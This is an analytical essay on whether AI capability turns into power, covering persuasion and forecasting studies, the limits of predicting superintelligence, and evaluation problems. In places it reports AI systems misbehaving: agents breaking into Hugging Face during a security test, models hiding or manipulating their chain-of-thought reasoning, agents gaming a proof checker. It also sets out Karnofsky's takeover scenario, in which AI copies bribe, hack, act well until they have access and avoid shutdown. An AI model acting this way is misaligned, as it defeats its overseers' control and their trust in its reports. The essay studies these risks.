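In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish explains the disagreement as one about whether capability leads to power. People on one side expect more capable systems to become more powerful almost automatically, so they focus on keeping control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation can stop capability from turning into power. For example, a bank could let an AI system recommend loans but give it no access to accounts, record everything it did, and have an employee approve large payments. The system could then become much more capable without gaining much more power.

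This works only as long as people keep withholding access. A bank whose rivals let AI approve loans within seconds would be under pressure to do the same. The comparison with AI-assisted people is also less reassuring if those people accept whatever the AI recommends.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people already perform close to the limit in many areas, including forecasting and persuasion, because the outcomes are partly random. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

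### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, then rated it again. Software randomly assigned participants to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about something neutral. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points.

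| Human persuaders | Effect compared with neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The last row compares them only with the AI in that second experiment.

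The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It produced messages of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups that made more claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI was superhuman at this task in the way a speed superintelligence would be, and showed no sign of a deeper understanding of people.

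In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

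The results are good evidence that trained people are not near the limit of persuasion in short text conversations with strangers. They don't test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because changing an opinion or giving away 21 pence hardly goes against anyone's self-interest in the way that emptying a savings account for a fraudster does. The human persuaders also had no automated tools during the conversations, since the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust.

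### Forecasting

Forecasting has a ceiling that is easy to calculate in simple cases. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could gather, the favourite in each of many elections has a 70% chance of winning. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who always forecasts 70% will average

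0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

An overconfident forecaster who always says 80% will have an average error of 0.22. A perfect forecaster would still average 0.21, which Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible error. But this minimum depends on the evidence available. A forecaster who found a reliable local poll that everyone else had missed might be able to say 95% for one election and 40% for another.

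AI forecasting improved quickly in 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September, according to the Hindustan Times, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

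The July result is weaker than it sounds. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The test also showed some systems the betting odds, and Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis posted on a forum, found that no entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten the prices.

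The cup is more recent evidence, but a single tournament involves a lot of luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement but that speed makes up for it, since an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. To answer one question in the cup, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. As with persuasion, most of the AI's advantage seems to come from handling more information.

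*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. That seems premature. AI has caught up with some of the best individual forecasters, but nobody has shown that it clearly beats a well-run team on geopolitical questions. Astral Codex Ten suggests watching whether AI levels off around the best humans. If it does, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that people are close to the limit, but if it keeps improving, they are probably wrong.

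Most tournaments also test predictions of what will happen, but evaluating a plan requires answering conditional questions about what would happen if someone carried it out. A system could therefore win tournaments and still judge its own plans poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

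### Whether a catastrophe would need superintelligence

AI could be dangerous even if intelligence beyond the human level added little to persuasion and forecasting. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. If the copies shared an aim that conflicted with human interests, people would face a hostile population the size of a large country's. The copies could seize power by means similar to those people have used, such as earning money, breaking into computers, doing research, bribing or threatening people, and setting up hardware that nobody could easily switch off. They wouldn't need to discover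 new physics or outwit everyone.

The main objection is that large numbers alone would not give the copies control. They would start out on computers that people own, with no territory, weapons or legal rights. Prisoners usually outnumber their guards but rarely take over the prison, because the guards hold the keys and watch for signs of a plot. The copies would have to agree on an aim and coordinate in secret, and any one of them might report the others.

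Karnofsky expected people to give AI much of its access voluntarily. Companies and armies would put AI in charge of more and more because it was useful, and systems with harmful aims could behave well until they had enough access. His argument therefore depends much more on how much access people give AI, and whether the copies share an aim, than on how intelligent each copy is. Narayanan and Kapoor also think control is what matters, so he is closer to them on this point than his conclusion suggests.

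The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the more familiar argument, which does rely on superintelligence. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), they describe it as combining two claims. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. The second, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Together, the claims seem to imply that people could lose control to a machine with a terrible goal, such as turning everything into paperclips.

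Müller and Cannon think that "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through the argument. In the claim about goals, it means skill at achieving whatever goal one has. Müller himself had described intelligent behaviour in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) as "complex behaviour that is conducive to reaching goals". But they argue that the claim about losing control needs general intelligence like that of people, who can also ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. A machine that could do this might decide that paperclips were pointless. If it couldn't, it would lack an ability that every thoughtful adult has, so there would be less reason to think it could outmanoeuvre humanity.

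One reply is to use Bostrom's definition in both claims. A machine that outperformed people at virtually every cognitive task would also be better at moral philosophy. It could explain very well why paperclips don't matter, yet it might still go on making them. Similarly, a fraudster can understand why fraud is wrong and carry on, because knowing the argument doesn't make him care about it. Müller and Cannon could answer that such a machine isn't really reflecting on its goals. But people could still lose control to it if it was better than them at planning, persuading and breaking into computers. Müller and Cannon accept that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

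## What can be known in advance about a superintelligence

Vernor Vinge first encountered the difficulty of predicting a superintelligence while writing fiction. His published story "Bookworm, Run!" was about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence. He thought the important story was its sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes Vinge's recollection of the letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993, Vinge thought that science fiction writers in general had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

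An author who could always write down exactly what a character would think of would be as clever as the character. Novelists can get around this by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, or by inventing a murder first and then letting the detective "deduce" it. These methods let a slow author write a fast mind fairly well, but they don't supply ideas that nobody has had. A novelist in 1850 could have described a physicist whom everyone admired, but could not have written out that physicist's theory of relativity.

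### Predicting the result without the moves

The same argument applies to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move in every position could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves without a machine's help. Someone with a second copy of the program could predict every move by running it, but only once the program existed.

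The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to work on the risks of superintelligence, added that as a player gets stronger, we become less sure of the next move but more sure of the result. Suppose a weaker player can guess half of a stronger one's moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But if the stronger player is rated 800 points higher, Elo's formula gives that player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 99%, so the weaker player can still be almost certain of losing.

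*Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move, such as 5% each if there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your expectations about any single move are the same for both opponents, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You would also think that a surprising move from Deep Blue was probably good for a reason you had missed, but that the same move from RandomBlue was probably bad.

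The difference comes from knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win. A forecast like this requires knowing the goal and the game, and both are less certain outside chess.

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the code, but developers of current models try to instil goals through training and can't be sure what a model has learned. *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test that July. The agents kept to the boundary against tricking people into helping them, but they crossed others, going against the spirit of values they had learned elsewhere. A prediction based on the values OpenAI meant to teach them would have been right about the first boundary and wrong about the rest.

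A superintelligence's options in the real world are also less clear than the moves in a game such as chess. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a beginner facing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't upset the board. Nobody could list all the options open to a system with money and an internet connection, because its plan might rely on a software flaw or a gap in the law that no person has noticed. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, however, people already know the best play, so a superintelligence would draw against a careful child.

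Some predictions about a superintelligence are possible without knowing its final goal. If explorers found an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could tell that it moved fluids and electricity efficiently without knowing why. Genewein and colleagues list some sub-goals that would help with almost any final goal, including getting energy and hardware, saving time and avoiding being switched off. This reasoning applies only to a system that pursues goals over long periods. Knowing the sub-goals is also not enough to predict how the system would pursue them. If it needed more electricity, it might buy it, ask for it or steal it.

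### Floors, ceilings, trends and comparisons

Aguirre's chapter in Keep the Future Human calls superintelligence "by definition unpredictable by us", and then describes a minimum for it, a large number of fast, well-coordinated AGIs. The two statements are compatible, since we can know that a box weighs over a kilogram without knowing its exact weight. We can also infer a minimum from a definition. If a superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of experts at virtually everything, it could presumably design an airliner at least as good as one that takes thousands of engineers several years. Minimums help with planning, because a government that couldn't cope with the minimum couldn't cope with anything more capable.

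People may mistake the minimum capabilities of a superintelligence for a full description of it. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence stopped at a humanlike mind running fast, and compared this to speeding up a dog's mind. A dog trying to picture people might imagine a large pack of very fast dogs. It would miss language, farming and law, and it would overestimate people's sense of smell. A minimum based on copies of an AGI also depends on the copies being able to work together, and it may be lower than it looks because the copies share errors.

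Theory and physics set maximums on what a superintelligence could do, but even an exact maximum may apply only to a case that rarely comes up. Suppose someone picks one item at random from a list of 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰, and you may ask ten yes-or-no questions about it. Each answer can at best halve the list, so ten answers leave 1,024 items, and a single guess then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. AIXI, the theoretical optimum, could do no better. But people don't pick at random. They think of elephants and pianos far more often than of obscure mosses, so a player who understands people can do much better than the calculation suggests. The same is true of guessing passwords that people choose.

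Genewein and colleagues make the same point about chess. Unless there is a mathematical shortcut, perfect play requires searching a game tree far too large even for very advanced computers, so they conclude that a superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess. But a program doesn't need perfect play to beat everybody. A useful prediction about what a superintelligence can't do would have to identify a problem that is hard to solve exactly and has no good approximate solution, and theorists know much less about such problems.

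It may sometimes be impossible to know in advance how well a future system could perform. A similar problem arises in data compression. For any computer file, there is a shortest program that reproduces it exactly, and any shorter program can reproduce it only imperfectly. How close the best program of a given shorter length can get depends on the file, and in general the only way to find out is to run all the programs of that length and check their outputs. Compression and prediction are closely related, so Genewein and colleagues expect the same obstacle to working out how well a future system could predict something with limited resources.

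They therefore recommend starting from evidence and adding theory to it. Researchers fit "scaling laws" to the results of smaller models and use them to predict the results of larger ones. These predictions have worked very well for models of the same family but have failed in other settings. Even when a trend is steady, uncertainty about its rate makes forecasts imprecise after a few years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will be 100,000 times larger after five years. If the true rate is somewhere between fivefold and twentyfold, it will be between 3,125 and 3.2 million times larger. Nobody has a reliable formula for predicting abilities such as good judgement from the amount of compute.

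Progress is even harder to predict when AI speeds up research while the remaining problems get more difficult. If research effort grows by 60% a year and the effort each advance requires grows by 50%, progress after ten years will be about 1.9 times as fast as at the start. If the required effort grows by 70% instead, progress will slow to about 0.55 times its original speed. In the first year or two, the available data might not be enough to distinguish between these cases.

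Comparison with the past is the most vivid but least exact way to predict what a superintelligence could do. A letter attributed to the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon describes vehicles that move without animals, flying machines, and large ships that one man can steer. Whoever wrote it didn't know about engines, but knew what people wanted and guessed that someone would find a way to build it. This suggests that we might foresee some of a superintelligence's achievements but not its methods. However, we remember these predictions because they came true. Medieval scholars were just as hopeful about turning lead into gold, and they couldn't tell which hopes were sound. The comparison also fails to separate the effects of greater intelligence from those of seven centuries of accumulated knowledge and industry.

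In an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that insects predict us rather well on the few matters that concern them. He was answering the familiar idea that a posthuman mind would be to us as we are to insects, which people usually take to mean that we couldn't understand it at all. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches have lived off us successfully for ages. In the same way, we might predict a few simple things about a superintelligence without following its thoughts. But this depends partly on which insects we think of, since species that lost their habitat to a new motorway had no instinct that could have warned them.

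### Mistakes of imagination

High ability doesn't imply a human personality or human common sense, though the easiest way to picture a superintelligence is as a very clever human. In his chapter, Aguirre asks readers to picture full AGI by combining the ten most capable people they know into one who speaks 100 languages and never gets tired. The exercise helps people take the idea seriously, but it may also lead them to expect the system to get bored, want admiration, or have the common sense of any educated adult. Pachocki argues that because machine intelligence comes from a different process, we can't assume it holds human principles by default, or that it applies them to new situations as people would.

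Physical and logical limits apply to a superintelligence whether or not people can follow its reasoning, so others go too far in the opposite direction when they picture it as able to do anything. They often start from the reasonable thought that it might find a method we can't foresee, then wrongly conclude that it could do whatever we can't rule out. Similarly, our ignorance of Deep Blue's next move is no reason to think that it can win when it has only a king left.

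A third mistake is to rank all minds on a single scale, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and AI moving past them. *Keep the Future Human* objects that people differ too much for there to be a single "human level", and that intelligence has many dimensions, which may combine differently in AI than in people. Suppose two systems differ in ten independent abilities, and each system is equally likely to be ahead on any of them. The chance that one system is ahead on all ten is 1 in 512. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so the true chance is higher, but the question of which system is more intelligent overall often has no answer.

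Pachocki writes that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, if it surpasses enough of them. Thinking of intelligence as a ladder can make people complacent about this. Someone who sees a system fail at a child's puzzle may conclude that it is still below the child and so can't be dangerous.

### Whether anyone could prove the claims wrong

Critics say that if nobody can imagine what a superintelligence would do, nobody can show that a claim about it is false, because a believer can explain any feat by saying that the system would find a way. The economist Robin Hanson made a milder version of this complaint in 1998, after trying to get the participants in the email debate to examine exactly what Vinge was predicting. Vinge replied, in a response that Finney and colleagues include, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less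 understandable" than past advances, and that this did not specify what the world would then be like. Hanson gave up because, as far as he could see, Vinge meant only that there would be big changes once there were superhumans.

Some people who took the idea seriously also criticized it. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick et al., 2013) collects comments on Vinge by several writers, including Bostrom and the futurist Anders Sandberg. Sandberg complained that many discussions stop once somebody says that we can't predict anything after the singularity, much as a believer might end an argument with "It is the Will of God". Bostrom pointed out that total unpredictability is a very strong claim, since it means both that we don't know what would happen and that we can't find out. If that were true, trying to make the arrival of superintelligence go well would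 be pointless, because nobody could tell which actions would help.

The criticism is fair against vague claims, but not against claims that state a task, the available evidence and a result that would prove them wrong. AI Impacts, a research group, has published one such claim about pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times (5¹²) and is as large as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so no system, however intelligent, can predict its path among the disks for more than 12 bounces. A machine that regularly predicted 20 bounces would prove the claim wrong. The claim is only about prediction. A player with flippers can still get a very high score by repeatedly correcting the ball's path.

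A claim about what a superintelligence *could* do is harder to test, because if a system fails, the claim's supporters can say it wasn't a superintelligence. To prevent this, the claim has to identify the system by something other than its success. Demis Hassabis, quoted by Genewein and colleagues, has proposed giving an AI system the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. In 2025, Hassabis said that the answer was clearly no. One could then claim that a system trained with a thousand times as much effective compute as the largest models of 2026, but on nothing written after 1910, would find the theory within a year. This may well be false, but the outcome would be informative, provided that the developers kept later physics out of the training data.

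### Pachocki's view from inside OpenAI

Pachocki's essay of 6 September 2026 suggests that the companies building these systems have a limited advantage over outsiders in predicting them. He describes deep learning as largely an experimental science. OpenAI makes testable predictions, but its large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. The results become harder to interpret as the systems improve. There is no satisfactory theory of how a model applies what it has learned to new situations, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

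He adds that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. This weakens forecasts based on test scores, because tests cover the easily measured abilities. A model's strengths also depend partly on what its developer chooses to work on. Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research, but it gives priority to automating AI research. A trend line drawn through the models' mathematics results would therefore partly reflect OpenAI's priorities.

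Counting activity is much easier than judging ability, as figures from a companion post by OpenAI illustrate. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Neither figure measures the quality of the agents' ideas.

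OpenAI has tried to learn about its models by reading their reasoning as well as checking their answers. It rewards a model for the outcome and avoids training on the written chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this method less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down.

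Based on internal results, he strongly expects that progress could continue at this speed until AI systems largely drive their own development, with capability jumps in the next few years at least as large as the recent ones. Outsiders can't check those results, and OpenAI benefits if investors believe him. The forecast also has no unit for measuring capability, and if it is becoming "increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable" a system is, as he writes, it will be difficult to tell whether the next jump was larger than the last. His admissions of ignorance are easier to believe because they give customers and regulators a reason to be more careful with OpenAI's products.

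### Tests that people can't mark

An examiner can set problems she can't solve, as long as someone can mark the answers. For example, she can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant and ask a system to recover them from the product. She couldn't do this herself, but she knows the answer because she chose the primes. Most questions that people would want to ask a superintelligence, such as how to end a war or reform a pension system, can't be built from a known answer in this way, and an examiner who can't tell a brilliant answer from a plausible bad one can't mark either.

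Genewein and colleagues call the wider difficulty the "evaluation problem" and list it among the possible obstacles between AGI and superintelligence. AI models already reach top scores on new tests sooner and sooner. Beyond the human level, people can no longer provide reference answers, or can't check the system's answers quickly enough. The obvious test for a superintelligence as the DeepMind researchers define it would be a years-long contest against thousands of experts, which they admit is completely impractical. They also doubt that we would recognise a superintelligence if we gave it only everyday tasks, such as a tax return, which it might fill in exactly as a good accountant would.

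The problem affects development as well as measurement, because developers improve a system by rewarding better results. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the official answers to 50 of them are wrong. A system that always gives the right answer will score 950. One that has learned the mistakes in the answer key can score 1,000, so training for a higher score would favour the worse system. This can stall progress or, worse, produce a system that is very good at something nobody wanted.

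According to Genewein and colleagues, groups of agents do this regularly when they have a goal, an automatic evaluator and plenty of computing power. If ordinary methods fail, they begin to coordinate and try other approaches, and they may come across behaviour that the evaluator's designers never thought to look for. In the experiment where agents cheated by exploiting a bug in a proof checker, though, some of the others objected. They told their peers about the cheating, tried to alert the organisers of the simulated conference and finally staged a boycott. The researchers think the objectors could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human. That is promising, but it depends on the honest agents recognising the cheating and not being persuaded to accept it.

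People can test AI systems without knowing the answers themselves. Games between chess engines show which is stronger, even when no person understands the moves. One AI system could also write problems for another, although this wouldn't expose weaknesses that both systems share. Another test is how well a system compresses data. If it gives probability *p* to the symbol that comes next in a file, it can store that symbol in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A system that typically gives the right symbol a probability of 1/2 needs about one bit per symbol, while one that typically gives it 1/8 needs about three. Anyone can check the result by unpacking the file and comparing it with the original, and scores can keep improving past the human level. The files shouldn't consist of human writing, because that would reward a system for imitating people. A test called SuperARC avoids this by using computer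 programs to generate its puzzles, which can be made steadily more complex.

All of these measure something real, but none covers medicine, diplomacy or running a company. Genewein and colleagues consider how to design a practical test for *general* superhuman ability an unsolved problem. They suggest instead giving systems open-ended goals, such as advancing science, and seeing what the systems achieve. This comes closest to measuring what people care about, but the feedback is rare and slow. If a discovery takes two years to confirm and companies release new models every few months, the developer will have replaced the model by the time the discovery is confirmed.
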